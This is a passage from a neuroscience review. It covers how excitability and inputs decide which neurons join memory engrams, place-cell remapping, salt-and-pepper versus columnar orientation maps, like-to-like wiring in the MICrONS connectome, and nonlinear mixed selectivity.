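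Rogerson, Jayaprakash and colleagues (2016), in *Molecular and Cellular Mechanisms for Trapping and Activating Emotional Memories*, made some neurons more excitable with a five-second pulse of light just before each training trial. When they later activated the same neurons without playing the tone, the mice froze for 16% of the time, compared with 3.5% for mice that had not received the pulses before training. The pulses had changed which neurons carried the memory without noticeably changing the memory itself, since both groups had learned to fear the tone equally well.

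### Natural differences in excitability

These experiments show that excitability can determine which neurons are recruited, but the differences they created may be much larger than those in an untouched brain. In *Arc expression identifies the lateral amygdala fear memory trace*, Gouty-Colomer, Hosseini and colleagues (2015) looked for natural differences, using mice whose neurons glowed after switching on the gene *Arc*. The glowing neurons were more excitable than their neighbours and more likely to be recruited to new fear memories.

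In *Excitability mediates allocation of pre-configured ensembles to a hippocampal engram*, Mocle, Ramsaran and colleagues (2024) followed neurons in CA1, the main output region of the hippocampus, from days before training until recall. The neurons that joined the engram had been more active than others three hours before training, but not 24 hours before. Silencing the neurons that had been active three hours before training disrupted the memory, while silencing those active a day before did not. Excitability therefore predicts recruitment only a short time in advance.

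The neurons also competed partly as groups. Mocle and colleagues found stable groups that tended to fire together and whose activity rose and fell over days. The groups that were more active before training joined the engram. *Brain Star Award Winner Andrew Mocle*, the Canadian Association for Neuroscience's profile of the lead researcher, reports that engram cells were already firing together five days before training. If one member of a group joins a memory, the others are more likely to join too, so drawing cells independently at random is the wrong null model.

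Researchers have recently looked for the source of excitability in how DNA is packaged. Tarulli, Toscano‐Rivalta and colleagues (2025), in *Writing the Engram*, review experiments on epigenetic state, meaning chemical marks that alter how readily a cell uses its genes without changing the DNA sequence. In one experiment from their own laboratory, lateral amygdala neurons differed naturally in acetylation, a mark that loosens the packaging. Raising acetylation in some neurons made them more excitable and more likely to join a fear memory, and silencing those neurons blocked recall. Other groups influenced which neurons were recruited in the dentate gyrus by changing methylation, a different mark, on DNA or on the proteins that package it. As with CREB, these changes did not make the engram larger.

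Epigenetic marks probably act through neurons' excitability. In the simulations of Delamare, Wagle and colleagues (2026), *A computational framework for epigenetic plasticity in memory*, marking 20% of neurons beforehand had no effect on which ones joined a memory unless their excitability also rose. But they built the model so that marks take effect only once a neuron is firing, which largely guarantees that result.

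### Memories formed a few hours apart

Learning raises the excitability of the neurons involved for several hours, so a second event during that time should recruit some of the same cells. In 2016 Denise Cai, Alcino Silva and colleagues tested this by placing mice in three different boxes, the second seven days after the first and the third five hours after the second. They later shocked the mice in the third box. The mice then also froze in the second box, where they had never been shocked, and froze less in the first. Boxes visited five hours apart also shared more active CA1 cells than boxes visited a week apart.

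Asim Rashid, Josselyn and colleagues reported a similar effect in the lateral amygdala the same year. Fear memories formed six hours apart shared neurons, but those formed a day apart used largely separate ones. In both studies, the interval between two events of the same kind affected how many cells their memories shared.

### Predictable, but arbitrary with respect to content?

Reviews and research papers often conclude from such results that allocation, the assignment of neurons to a memory, "is not random", as Rogerson and colleagues put it. That is correct if "random" means that every neuron has an equal chance of being chosen. But the choice can be predictable without depending on the memory's content, as with the new fruit and the new cheese.

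Let P(*i* | *m*) be the probability that neuron *i* joins the engram for memory *m*. Selection is purely random if this probability is the same for every neuron. It is arbitrary with respect to content if each neuron's probability is the same for every memory. The table gives invented probabilities for two neurons and two memories.

| What decides recruitment | Neuron 1, tone memory | Neuron 1, taste memory | Neuron 2, tone memory | Neuron 2, taste memory |
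|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Excitability alone | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Existing inputs alone | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |

The amygdala experiments rule out the first row. To separate the second row from the third, an experimenter has to change the memory.

Zhou and colleagues came close to doing this. They trained mice to fear a tone, then used a virus to give some amygdala neurons extra CREB, and three days later taught the same mice to avoid a taste. Silencing the CREB neurons weakened the taste memory but left the tone memory intact. In their other experiments, the same treatment before tone training had recruited the CREB neurons to the tone memory. The neurons were recruited to whichever memory the mouse formed while they were excitable. But because the virus determined which neurons became excitable, the result shows only that excitability can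 recruit a neuron to either memory, not that an undisturbed brain recruits neurons regardless of a memory's content.

Recruitment probably depends on a neuron's inputs as well as its excitability. About 30% of lateral amygdala neurons receive no signal about the tone, so they are unlikely to strengthen their response to it. Holtmaat and Caroni (2016), in *Functional and structural underpinnings of neuronal assembly formation in learning*, list both synaptic activation and relative excitability as likely determinants of recruitment. Excitability also doesn't always predict which neurons are recruited. Young neurons in the adult dentate gyrus are unusually excitable, but Colón and colleagues report that tagging studies found no preference for them over mature cells.

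Delamare, Feitosa Tomé and Clopath (2024), in *Intrinsic Neural Excitability Biases Allocation and Overlap of Memory Engrams*, modelled both influences together. Each simulated neuron has a net drive

*drive*ᵢ = Σ *W*ᵢⱼ*r*ⱼ + Σ *F*ᵢₖ*s*ₖ − (*I*₀ + *I*₁ Σ *r*ⱼ) + *ε*ᵢ

Here *r*ⱼ is the firing rate of neuron *j* in the network and *s*ₖ is the firing rate of input neuron *k*. *W* holds the connections within the network, which learning changes, and *F* holds the fixed connections from the inputs. The bracketed term is inhibition, which grows with the total activity of the network, and *ε*ᵢ is the excitability of neuron *i*. A neuron settles at a firing rate equal to its drive, or at zero if the drive is negative.

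In the simulated network, a context (the box the animal is in) activates ten input neurons at a rate of 4. Fifteen of the network's neurons have connections of strength 0.3 from these inputs, so each receives 10 × 4 × 0.3 = 12 units. The others have connections of strength 0.2 and receive 8. Initial excitability varies at random, mostly by less than one unit, which is too little to make up the difference of 4. In one simulation, seven of the 15 well-connected neurons joined the engram. All 15 received the same input, so only the random differences in excitability could have determined which seven joined.

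Learning then raises a neuron's excitability to about 3.5 units, and the increase decays with a time constant of 24 hours. About 2.7 units remain after six hours and about 1.3 after a day. Neither amount closes the gap alone, but the neurons of the first memory also excite one another. In the simulations, memories formed six hours apart overlapped more than those formed a day apart, as in the experiments.

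The model can't show how large the input bias is in a real brain, because the modellers chose the strengths of 0.3 and 0.2. It does suggest that inputs, which depend on content, determine which neurons are likely candidates, and that excitability, which doesn't depend on content, determines which of them are recruited. The choice would then be arbitrary within a pool of similarly connected neurons, but not across the whole region.

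Valence, whether an experience is good or bad, may divide neurons into separate pools. Colón and colleagues contrast the dentate gyrus, where experimenters have switched an engram from supporting fear to supporting approach, with regions that have fixed populations for good and bad outcomes. The basolateral amygdala is the usual example of such a region. A food reward and a shock should recruit partly different neurons there, regardless of how excitable each neuron is at the time.

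A decisive experiment would measure both the inputs and the excitability of many neurons, randomly assign each animal to form one of two memories, and test whether knowing which memory an animal formed improved the prediction of which neurons were recruited. None of the amygdala experiments did this.

### Place cells

The hippocampus offers something closer to that test, because the same neurons can be recorded in many places. A place cell fires when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. Neighbouring place cells in CA1 usually have fields in unrelated locations, so the tissue contains no obvious map of the room. If the animal moves to a sufficiently different room, some cells fall silent, others become active, and those active in both rooms take up fields that bear little relation to their old ones. Researchers call this remapping. (Place codes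 also change slowly within a single familiar room, over days.)

In 2014 Dylan Rich, Albert Lee and colleagues recorded CA1 cells in rats exploring a track more than 40 metres long. Some cells had many place fields and others had few or none. The data fitted a model in which each cell has its own rate of forming fields, but the fields are equally likely to fall anywhere along the track. This corresponds to the second row of the table, where the probability of recruitment differs between neurons but not between the places they might represent.

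Excitability seems to be one reason some cells are more likely than others to form place fields. According to *The Quest for the Hippocampal Memory Engram*, a review, CA1 cells that were relatively excitable just before an animal explored a new environment were more likely to become place cells there. The review also describes experiments in which exciting a silent cell at a particular spot turned it into a place cell for that spot.

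Jeffrey Magee's group found a mechanism that can recruit a neuron in a single step. A CA1 neuron sometimes produces a plateau potential, a strong, prolonged electrical event in its dendrites, the branches that receive most of its synapses. One such event can create a place field by the animal's next lap of the track, because it strengthens inputs that were active up to a few seconds before or after it. When the experimenters triggered the event by injecting current, the field appeared near the location they had chosen. A cell must therefore have usable inputs for many places, and the timing of one event can determine which one it represents.

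Existing inputs can also favour one location. In 2012 Lee's group injected a small, steady current into silent CA1 cells that had seemed to have no preferred location. The current was the same at every point on the track, yet some of the cells began to fire in one particular place. The current carried no information about location, so the cells' inputs must have supplied it.

George Dragoi and Susumu Tonegawa argued in 2011 that whole firing sequences exist before the experience they come to represent. They recorded hippocampal cells in resting mice that had not yet seen a new track. The cells' firing order during rest matched the order of their later place fields on the track more often than expected by chance. For example, if cell 4 tends to fire just before cell 9 during rest, cell 9's field should come just after cell 4's.

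In 2015, David Foster's group reported finding no such sequences in rats before the animals had experienced the track. The disagreement is partly about which shuffle of the data to use for comparison. Cells differ in how often they fire and which others they fire with, and a shuffle that removes those differences along with the firing order makes a match look more surprising than it is. Even if the sequences are real, they restrict which cells fire together and in what order, but not which sequence will represent which track.

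There is firmer evidence that some cells tend to fire together. In 2022 Roman Huszár, György Buzsáki and colleagues labelled CA1 neurons in mouse embryos by the day the cells were born, then recorded them in the adult mice. Neurons born on the same day were more likely to fire together than neurons born on different days, and their place fields overlapped more. The overlap persisted when the mice moved to another environment, even though the fields changed. Knowing where one cell fires in a new room therefore helps predict where another cell born on the same day will fire, but birth dates alone don't predict where either cell will fire.

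## Position and wiring of similarly tuned neurons in sensory cortex

In the hippocampus, neighbouring place cells usually have unrelated fields, yet cells born on the same day tend to fire together. In sensory cortex too, a neuron's position and its connections can differ in what they indicate about its tuning. This difference is easier to study in sensory cortex because an experimenter can control what an animal sees, feels or hears while recording thousands of neighbouring cells.

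### Orientation columns and salt-and-pepper maps

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first cortical area that signals from the eyes reach. Each neuron there responds to light in only a small part of the visual field, called its receptive field. Many respond best when an edge or bar in the receptive field lies at a particular angle, the neuron's preferred orientation. To measure this tuning, experimenters show an animal striped patterns at many angles and record the response *R* to each. A common index of orientation selectivity is

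OSI = (*R*ₚᵣₑf − *R*ₒᵣₜₕ) / (*R*ₚᵣₑf + *R*ₒᵣₜₕ)

where *R*ₚᵣₑf is the response to the preferred orientation and *R*ₒᵣₜₕ the response to the one at right angles to it. A neuron that fires ten times for the first and twice for the second has an index of 8/12, or 0.67. One that responds equally to both has an index of 0.

Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that the preferred orientation of neurons in the cat's visual cortex depends on their position. They recorded cells with the same preferred orientation when they pushed an electrode straight down through the cortex, but the preference changed step by step when they pushed it in at a slant. The vertical groups of cells that share a preference are called orientation columns, and they repeat roughly every millimetre across the surface. Columns for all the orientations meet at points called pinwheel centres. *Visual cortical areas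 of the mouse* lists primates, carnivores, hoofed mammals and tree shrews among the animals with orientation columns.

An electrode samples only a few of the cells it passes, whereas two-photon calcium imaging can cover nearly all the cells in a small volume. The neurons contain a fluorescent indicator that glows only when it absorbs two infrared photons almost at once, which rarely happens outside the laser's focus. The glow therefore comes from a known spot, even a few hundred micrometres below the surface. Experimenters sweep the focus across the tissue while the animal watches the patterns, and so obtain a tuning curve for each cell.

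In 2005 Kenichi Ohki, Clay Reid and colleagues used this method in cats and rats. Fagan recounts in *Photons Light up Neuronal Circuits, Pinpoint Single Cells* that cat neurons preferring the same direction of movement lay together, with extremely sharp borders between groups. In the rat, neurons with different preferences were mixed together, and the distance between two cells had no significant relation to how much their preferences differed. Researchers call this a salt-and-pepper map. Individual rodent neurons can still be sharply tuned, so poor selectivity does not explain the lack of an orderly map.

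### Clusters that the first measurements missed

The salt-and-pepper description is slightly too strong. Ringach, Mineault and colleagues (2016), in *Spatial clustering of tuning in mouse primary visual cortex*, imaged 7,018 cells in 30 mice. They showed the mice striped patterns of random orientation and stripe width, four per second for 20 minutes, and correlated the tuning profiles of pairs of cells. Similarity declined with the distance between cells, whereas in a strict salt-and-pepper map it would not depend on distance. The length constant was 38 micrometres, which means that the extra similarity of close neighbours falls to about 37% of its starting value at that distance and to about 7% at 100 micrometres. Cells stacked above one another were also more alike than expected by chance, even 120 micrometres apart in depth.

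The effect is weak, and it reached significance in only 42 of 74 individual experiments. Ringach and colleagues also worked out why the rat study had missed it. Across all the published pairs, up to 250 micrometres apart, the correlation between distance and difference in preferred direction was only 0.07. Among pairs within 100 micrometres, it was 0.22 and significant. The many distant pairs, which showed no relation, had obscured the relation among nearby ones. Even among the nearby pairs, distance accounts for only about 5% of the variation. The group also chose the cut-off after looking at the data, which makes the p value somewhat too low, but their own recordings from mice support the same conclusion.

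Kondo, Yoshida and Ohki (2016), in *Mixed functional microarchitectures for orientation selectivity in the mouse primary visual cortex*, looked for order in minicolumns, vertical strings of cell bodies about 15 micrometres apart. Some orientations are more common than others in any given patch of mouse cortex, so some neighbours will match by chance. To allow for this, the group shuffled the preferred orientations among the cells of each patch 1,000 times while keeping the cells' positions. Cells in the same minicolumn had preferred orientations within 15 degrees of each other slightly more often than in the shuffled maps, and the difference was significant in layers 2/3 and 4, counting from the surface of the cortex.

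Minicolumns varied considerably around the average. In some, nearly all the cells had similar preferences, while others contained a mixture. The minicolumns with high similarity were scattered across the tissue and did not form a larger map. Kondo and colleagues found no order in preferred stripe width, but Ringach and colleagues found some.

Physical distance may also be the wrong variable for predicting how similarly two neurons are tuned. Neighbouring neurons in mouse V1 often have receptive fields in somewhat different parts of the visual field, and tuning similarity correlates better with receptive field overlap than with the distance between the cells. Arranging the cells by the part of the visual field they cover therefore removes some of the apparent disorder.

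### Local disorder inside the whisker map

In mice, each large whisker has its own column in the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch, and the columns are arranged like the whiskers on the snout. Dense clusters of cells called barrels mark the columns in layer 4, where most of the signals from the whiskers arrive. Neurons in this layer usually respond most strongly to their own column's whisker. Neurons above them, in layer 2/3, do so much less consistently.

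In *Tuning instability of non-columnar neurons in the salt-and-pepper whisker map*, Wang, LeMessurier and Feldman (2022) moved nine whiskers one at a time in ten awake mice and imaged 7,393 layer 2/3 pyramidal cells, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. About 30% responded to the whiskers, and about three-quarters of these had a single best whisker. They then stained the barrels to find out which column each cell was in.

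On average, 52% of the responsive cells in a column preferred that column's own whisker. Of all the cells that preferred a given whisker, only 42% lay in its column, but the group was centred there. Guessing a cell's best whisker from its column alone would therefore be right about half the time, compared with about one time in nine if cells for the nine whiskers were evenly mixed throughout the region.

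The strength of the order depends on the distance between the cells being compared.

| Distance between two cells | How their whisker tuning compares |
|---|---|
| Less than 20 micrometres | More similar than the trend at larger distances predicts |
| 30 to 200 micrometres, within one column | Similarity declines gradually |
| In different columns | The most common best whisker differs |

In a radius-limited shuffle of this tissue, swapping cells between distant columns would destroy the whisker map. Swapping them within a column would preserve the map and remove only the gradual decline and the small clusters. Swapping cells less than 20 micrometres apart would change little, partly because such neighbours are alike. A shuffle that changes nothing can therefore indicate either random or uniform tuning. In whisker cortex, the mixing is most obvious at scales between adjacent cells and whole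 columns, so order does not steadily decrease at smaller scales.

Small clusters could be an artefact of light from one cell leaking into the signal of the next. Wang and colleagues repeated the measurement in two mice whose indicator was confined to the cell nuclei, where leakage is much less of a problem, and found the clusters again. In mice trained to respond to a tone, slightly more cells preferred their own column's whisker than in mice trained to respond to the whiskers. Cells that preferred another column's whisker were the most likely to change their tuning over the following days.

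Mouse auditory cortex has a comparable map, in which the preferred pitch changes gradually along the surface. In 2010 two groups, one including Shihab Shamma and Patrick Kanold and the other including Israel Nelken and Adi Mizrahi, each imaged it cell by cell and found that neighbouring neurons often preferred quite different pitches. In 2014 John Issa, David Yue and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University reported more order in awake mice. Neighbours in the primary auditory area had similar tuning and followed the map closely, while neurons in a nearby secondary area were more mixed. The earlier recordings came from anaesthetised mice and used different indicators, which may explain some of the disagreement.

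### Why cats have orientation columns and mice do not

The statistical wiring hypothesis is one explanation of how random wiring could produce the cat's columns. The retina's output neurons, called ganglion cells, include ON cells, which respond to light, and OFF cells, which respond to dark. Each kind covers the retina in a fairly regular grid. According to the hypothesis, a V1 neuron draws its inputs at random, through a relay in the thalamus, from ganglion cells near the centre of its receptive field. Its strongest inputs will often come from one ON cell and an adjacent OFF cell. The neuron will then respond best to an edge that runs between the two, at right angles to the line joining them. Neighbouring V1 neurons draw on the same pair and so prefer the same orientation. The two grids also form a moiré pattern, as two overlaid pieces of wire mesh do, which makes the preferred orientations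 repeat at regular distances across the cortex.

If this were the whole explanation, random connections at the small scale would produce an orderly map at the large scale without any instruction for making one. Schottdorf, Keil and colleagues (2015), in *Random Wiring, Ganglion Cell Mosaics, and the Functional Architecture*, tested the hypothesis by measuring pinwheel density, the average number of pinwheel centres in a square whose side is the distance between neighbouring columns of the same orientation. In cats, ferrets, tree shrews and galagos (small primates), the density was statistically indistinguishable from π, or about 3.14. Random wiring from perfectly hexagonal grids gives a density of 2√3, or about 3.46, which is 10% too high. Neither making the grids irregular nor using the most realistic available model of the retina brought the density down to the observed value.

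A rival model, in which cortical neurons influence one another's preferences over long distances, predicts a pinwheel density of π. The pinwheel counts are therefore evidence against random retinal wiring as a full explanation of the maps in these four species. The retina could still supply a rough first pattern that interactions in the cortex then rearrange. Pinwheel counts also cannot test the hypothesis in mice, which have no pinwheels.

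Song, Jang and Paik (2019), in *Development of periodic and salt-and-pepper orientation maps from a common retinal origin*, propose that the same wiring mechanism produces either a smooth or a salt-and-pepper map, depending on the sizes of the retina and V1. If many V1 neurons share each pair of ganglion cells, preferred orientation changes smoothly from neuron to neuron. If V1 is small compared with the retina, neighboring neurons draw on different pairs, and their preferences look unrelated. The size of V1 matters because the retinal grids alone do not seem to explain salt-and-pepper maps. Lee, Jang and Paik (2016), in *Feedforward convergence between retina and primary visual cortex can determine the structure*, estimated the moiré pattern from rat retinas and found that it repeats over too long a distance to produce such a map.

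Comparisons between species give this idea some support. *Orientation pinwheels in primary visual cortex of a highly visual marsupial* compares the density of ganglion cells at the centre of the retina with the density at its edge. Every species studied with a ratio above 4 has pinwheels, including the wallaby, with a ratio of 20, and the mouse lemur, with 22. The agouti, a large rodent with a ratio of 2.9, lacks them. In *Optically imaged map of orientation preferences in visual cortex*, Jung, Almasi and colleagues (2020) use the grey squirrel to show that good vision alone does not produce orientation columns. The squirrel sees well and has a highly differentiated V1, but it has no orientation columns.

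However, few species have high ratios, and many of those are related and share other features of the visual system. The review *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics* notes that a direct link between the retinal ratio and map formation is still lacking.

A developmental explanation starts from sister neurons, which descend from the same dividing cell in the embryo. In mouse V1, sister neurons tend to have similar tuning and to connect with one another. Ringach and colleagues suggest that sisters spread further sideways in mice than in primates, so that different families intermingle. If sisters keep similar inputs from the eye as they disperse, this would also explain why overlap between receptive fields predicts tuning better than distance does. But the statistical wiring hypothesis also predicts this, because neurons with overlapping receptive fields receive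 signals from the same ganglion cells. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by comparing sisters with unrelated neurons whose receptive fields overlap just as much.

The form of the learning rule matters too. In a basic Hebbian rule, the connection *w*ᵢⱼ from input *j* to neuron *i* changes by

Δ*w*ᵢⱼ = *η* *x*ⱼ *y*ᵢ

where *x*ⱼ is the activity of the input, *y*ᵢ is the activity of the neuron and *η* sets the speed of learning. The rule contains no positions. If two neurons traded places before learning but kept their connections, each would end up with the tuning it would have had anyway, only in the other's place. When the initial connections bear no relation to position, the final tuning will not either. A salt-and-pepper map is then the default, and it is the columns that need an explanation.

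To produce columns, a modeller can let each neuron learn partly from its neighbours' activity:

Δ*w*ᵢⱼ = *η* *x*ⱼ Σₖ *h*(*d*ᵢₖ) *y*ₖ

Here *d*ᵢₖ is the distance between neurons *i* and *k*, and *h* is positive for close neighbours and often negative further away. Nearby neurons then strengthen the same inputs and come to prefer the same orientation. (Engineers can similarly create maps in artificial networks by adding a spatial penalty to the training.) *Origins of Functional Organization in the Visual Cortex* (Ibbotson and Jung, 2020) says that the prominent models of orientation maps combine Hebbian learning with interactions inside the cortex, and that the maps arise mainly from the interactions. Such interactions also occur outside V1, since an orientation map formed in the auditory cortex of ferrets after surgeons rerouted visual signals there.

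Mouse neurons interact more with near neighbours than with distant ones, so a rule with no distance term can only approximate them. A weak or very short-range *h* would produce a mixture of differently tuned neurons with slight clustering over a few tens of micrometres, which is roughly what the imaging shows. This explanation is plausible, but a model with an adjustable *h* could fit many maps, and the scattering of sister neurons could produce the same clusters.

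### Matching activity to synapses in one mouse

None of this shows how the scattered neurons connect with one another. To find out, researchers need to measure both the tuning and the synapses of the same cells, which until recently they could do only for small samples. The MICrONS project, a collaboration between several American institutions, measured both in about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how the project collected the data.

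At Baylor College of Medicine, a two-photon microscope recorded the mouse's neurons while it watched film clips and artificial patterns. The recordings, made over 14 sessions, covered about 76,000 excitatory neurons in V1 and three neighbouring visual areas. The mouse then went to the Allen Institute, where a team cut the same piece of brain into 27,972 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick. The team worked in shifts around the clock for 12 days to avoid losing consecutive slices. Five automated electron microscopes then photographed the slices over about six months. At Princeton University, software aligned the images and traced the cells through them, finding more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses.

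The team then matched cells in the electron microscope images to cells in the recordings. They used the arrangement of the cell bodies and the blood vessels visible in both sets of images as landmarks.

The number of neurons with both known tuning and known connections is much smaller than the headline figures. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) started with 13,952 neurons matched by hand between the two sets of images. Software often breaks an axon into pieces or joins it to the wrong cell, so people had to correct the axons one at a time. They corrected the axons of 148 neurons, which formed synapses on 4,811 other neurons with known responses.

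### Neurons with similar tuning connect more often

To compare tuning, Ding and colleagues trained an artificial network, or "digital twin", to predict each neuron's response to video. They used it to predict responses to 250 new ten-second clips, far more clips than the mouse had seen repeatedly. For each pair of neurons, they correlated the predicted responses and called the result the signal correlation. In other mice, the predicted correlations agreed closely with measured ones. The main findings also held when they used the mouse's recorded responses directly.

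Connected neurons had higher signal correlations than unconnected ones, a pattern known as like-to-like wiring. Earlier studies had found this pattern within small pieces of V1. The new data showed it within and between visual areas, including in connections from higher areas back to V1.

Like-to-like wiring could be a by-product of geometry, because an axon that grows into a region full of similarly tuned neurons will contact many of them even if it forms synapses at random. Ding and colleagues therefore compared each neuron's actual targets with two control groups: neurons in the same region whose dendrites never came near the axon, and neurons whose dendrites passed within 5 micrometres of the axon but received no synapse from it. The average signal correlation was highest for the actual targets, lower for the neurons the axon passed without connecting, and lowest for those it never approached.

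Axons therefore tend to run near the dendrites of similarly tuned neurons, and they are also more likely to form synapses with similarly tuned neurons among those within reach. The digital twin stores the visual features a neuron responds to separately from the location of its receptive field, so the effects of these two kinds of similarity could be separated. Axons ran further alongside dendrites when the two neurons shared either features or location. Where an axon and a dendrite were side by side, shared features made a synapse more likely, but a shared location generally did not.

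Geometry still explains much of the wiring. *Spatial continuity of neurons explains non-random network architecture* argues that the shapes of neurons alone make a network's connections depart from random. It builds a reference network from every place where a model axon comes close enough to a dendrite to form a synapse, and compares it with the MICrONS wiring. This argument concerns the overall pattern of connections, though, while the like-to-like result depends on which of the available dendrites receive a synapse.

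The preferences are also slight. V1 axons formed about 1.1 synapses per millimetre that they ran close to the dendrites of other V1 neurons. Similar tuning raised that rate but was far from guaranteeing a connection. Pairs with more similar responses also had larger synapses, but the reported correlation was 0.032, which accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in size. The p value given for the same comparison would imply a correlation of about 0.11, which would still account for little more than 1%.

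The result for orientation alone was less clear. In V1 as a whole, connected neurons had more similar preferred orientations than the controls. Within layer 2/3, where earlier studies had found such an effect, connected neurons again had similar preferences, but so did the unconnected controls. Ding and colleagues attribute this to one orientation being unusually common in the piece of V1 they examined. Without the nearby controls, an experimenter would have taken the shared preference as evidence of a wiring rule.

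The tracing was also incomplete. In a typical fully corrected axon, 43% of the endings inside the volume could not be followed further, so some neurons in the control groups probably did receive synapses that were missed. The real preference would then be somewhat stronger than measured. The statistics treat pairs of neurons as independent samples, but all the pairs come from one animal. The very small p values therefore show that the pattern is real in this mouse, but not how much it varies between mice.

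Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, found the same pattern with different measures of similarity. They used a model to generate the image that most excited each neuron, and a varied set of other images that also excited it strongly, then compared these between neurons in layer 2/3 of V1. On a scale where 1 means identical, the best images had an average similarity of 0.06 for connected pairs and 0.03 for nearby unconnected pairs. For the varied sets, the averages were 0.04 and 0.021. The 19 neurons with traced axons formed 706 connected pairs and 18,162 unconnected ones, so fewer than 4% of the pairs with an opportunity to connect had done so. The result shows that the rule does not depend on one measure of tuning, but it is not a replication in a new animal, because the data came from the MICrONS mouse. The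 two teams also overlap.

Evidence from other recordings is less direct. *Visual information is broadcast among cortical areas in discrete channels* uses noise correlations, which measure how much two neurons' responses vary together across repeated presentations of the same stimulus. These correlations depended on tuning even between neurons millimetres apart in different areas. The analysis sorted neurons into more than 60 tuning classes, which may or may not be natural types. Noise correlations can come from shared inputs as well as direct connections, so they suggest selective wiring but do not show where the synapses are.

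### Groups of targets and trained networks

Neurons that receive synapses from the same cell are more similar to one another than their individual similarities to that cell would predict. Suppose neuron A sends synapses to neurons B and C and has a signal correlation of 0.3 with each. If B and C have nothing in common except their resemblance to A, their correlation with each other should be 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. A higher value would mean that B and C share something beyond what each shares with A. For instance, A might respond to both vertical edges and fine textures, while its targets mainly share the preference for vertical edges.

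Ding and colleagues compared the real network with a simulated one whose neurons had the same spread of similarities and were connected according to the measured like-to-like rule. Neurons that shared an input were more alike in the real network than in the simulation for three of the four kinds of projection within and between V1 and the higher areas. The connections thus have some order that pairwise preferences alone do not capture.

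The group then looked for the same patterns in an artificial recurrent network, whose 1,000 units send signals to one another as well as receiving input. Nothing in its design required similar units to connect, but training it to classify images made like-to-like connections more common, to about the same small extent as in the mouse. Units that received a shared input also became more alike. Removing like-to-like connections caused more errors than removing random connections of the same strength.

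The network's units had no positions that affected learning, so selective wiring can develop without a map. This helps explain how a salt-and-pepper cortex could have such wiring. The result is weaker evidence about how mice acquire it, because the network learned by gradient descent, which adjusts every connection to reduce errors, and several different learning processes could produce the same selectivity.

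### Scattered in space but selectively connected

Shuffling neurons' positions cannot detect like-to-like wiring, because it leaves each neuron's tuning and synapses unchanged. A salt-and-pepper map therefore shows only that position is a poor guide to tuning, and the circuit's wiring may still be structured. But the preference for similarly tuned partners is a statistical trend that emerges over hundreds or thousands of pairs, and it is too weak to predict whether a particular pair of neurons connects.

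MICrONS recorded an adult brain, so it cannot show whether neurons connect because they have similar tuning or have similar tuning because they connect. In 2013 Ho Ko, Thomas Mrsic-Flogel and colleagues measured tuning and connections in layer 2/3 of V1 in younger mice of different ages. When the mice first opened their eyes, the neurons were already selective, but similarly tuned neurons did not yet connect preferentially. This preference appeared over the following weeks. The next year the group found that it also developed in mice raised in the dark, although its relation to the neurons' responses to natural scenes was weaker.

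In this part of the cortex, local connections seem to adjust to the neurons' existing tuning. Visual experience refines the wiring but is not needed to start it. This process could produce selectively connected groups even from a nearly arbitrary initial assignment of tuning to neurons.

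## Do neurons within one cortical area form types?

Similarly tuned neurons in mouse V1 connect slightly more often than others do, even though they lie scattered through the tissue. But neurons can resemble one another by degrees without belonging to distinct kinds. An area might contain one group of neurons for what the animal sees and another for what it is about to do, with the two groups intermingled. Alternatively, responses might vary continuously from neuron to neuron, so that any boundary between groups would be the experimenter's own. Researchers call a population's code categorical if its neurons fall into separate groups by response, and category-free if they don't. (*Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* discusses a different use of "categorical", for populations from which a simple readout can tell categories of object apart.)

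### Colour, shape and mixed selectivity

Mixed selectivity is linear if a neuron's response is the sum of the separate effects of several variables, and nonlinear if the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. The table shows hypothetical responses of four neurons to red and blue shapes.

| Stimulus | Colour neuron | Shape neuron | Linear mixture | Nonlinear mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
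| Red circle | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue square | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an animal has to press a lever for red circles and blue squares, but not for red squares or blue circles. This is the same kind of problem as responding to either of two smells but not to their blend, so no weighting of the colour and shape neurons will solve it. Adding the linear mixture doesn't help, because its response is the sum of their responses.

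The nonlinear neuron lets a downstream neuron separate the "press" stimuli from the others, as a cell for the blend did with the smells. The downstream neuron can add the responses of the colour and shape neurons and subtract twice the response of the nonlinear one, which gives 0 for both "press" stimuli and 1 for the others.

There are three ways to divide four stimuli into two pairs. The colour and shape neurons allow two of them, and the nonlinear neuron adds the third. With 16 stimuli, built from four two-valued features, there are 6,435 ways to divide them into equal halves, and neurons that each follow a single feature allow only a small minority. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, argue on these grounds that highly specialised neurons limit what a linear readout can do. (*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) compares mixed selectivity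 with "polysemantic" units, which respond to several features.)

Mixing can also make a code more reliable. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, considered stimuli with *K* features and neurons that each respond to one combination of *O* features. They found that the squared distance between the two most similar population responses, divided by the energy the population uses for firing, is 2*O*/*K*. For colour and shape, this ratio is 1 if each neuron responds to one feature and 2 if each neuron responds to one combination of the two. At equal energy, the closest responses in the combination code are about 1.4 times as far apart, so noise is less likely to turn one into another.

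Mixing requires a larger population. With six features of ten values each, a code without mixing needs 60 neurons, whereas a code with one neuron for every full combination needs a million. The latter code also generalises badly, because what a readout learns from the neuron for red circles does not apply to red squares.

In 2013 Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues looked for nonlinear mixing in 237 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. The monkeys had to remember two pictures in order and took one of two kinds of memory test, which gave 24 combinations of pictures and test. The neurons' responses to these combinations had nearly the highest dimension possible, so a linear readout could have divided the combinations in almost any way. When the monkeys made mistakes, the neurons still carried information about the pictures, but the dimension fell because the nonlinear part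 of the mixing weakened. The monkeys therefore probably used the mixed responses, although inattention could have caused both the errors and the lower dimension.

### Opposite answers from two studies of rats

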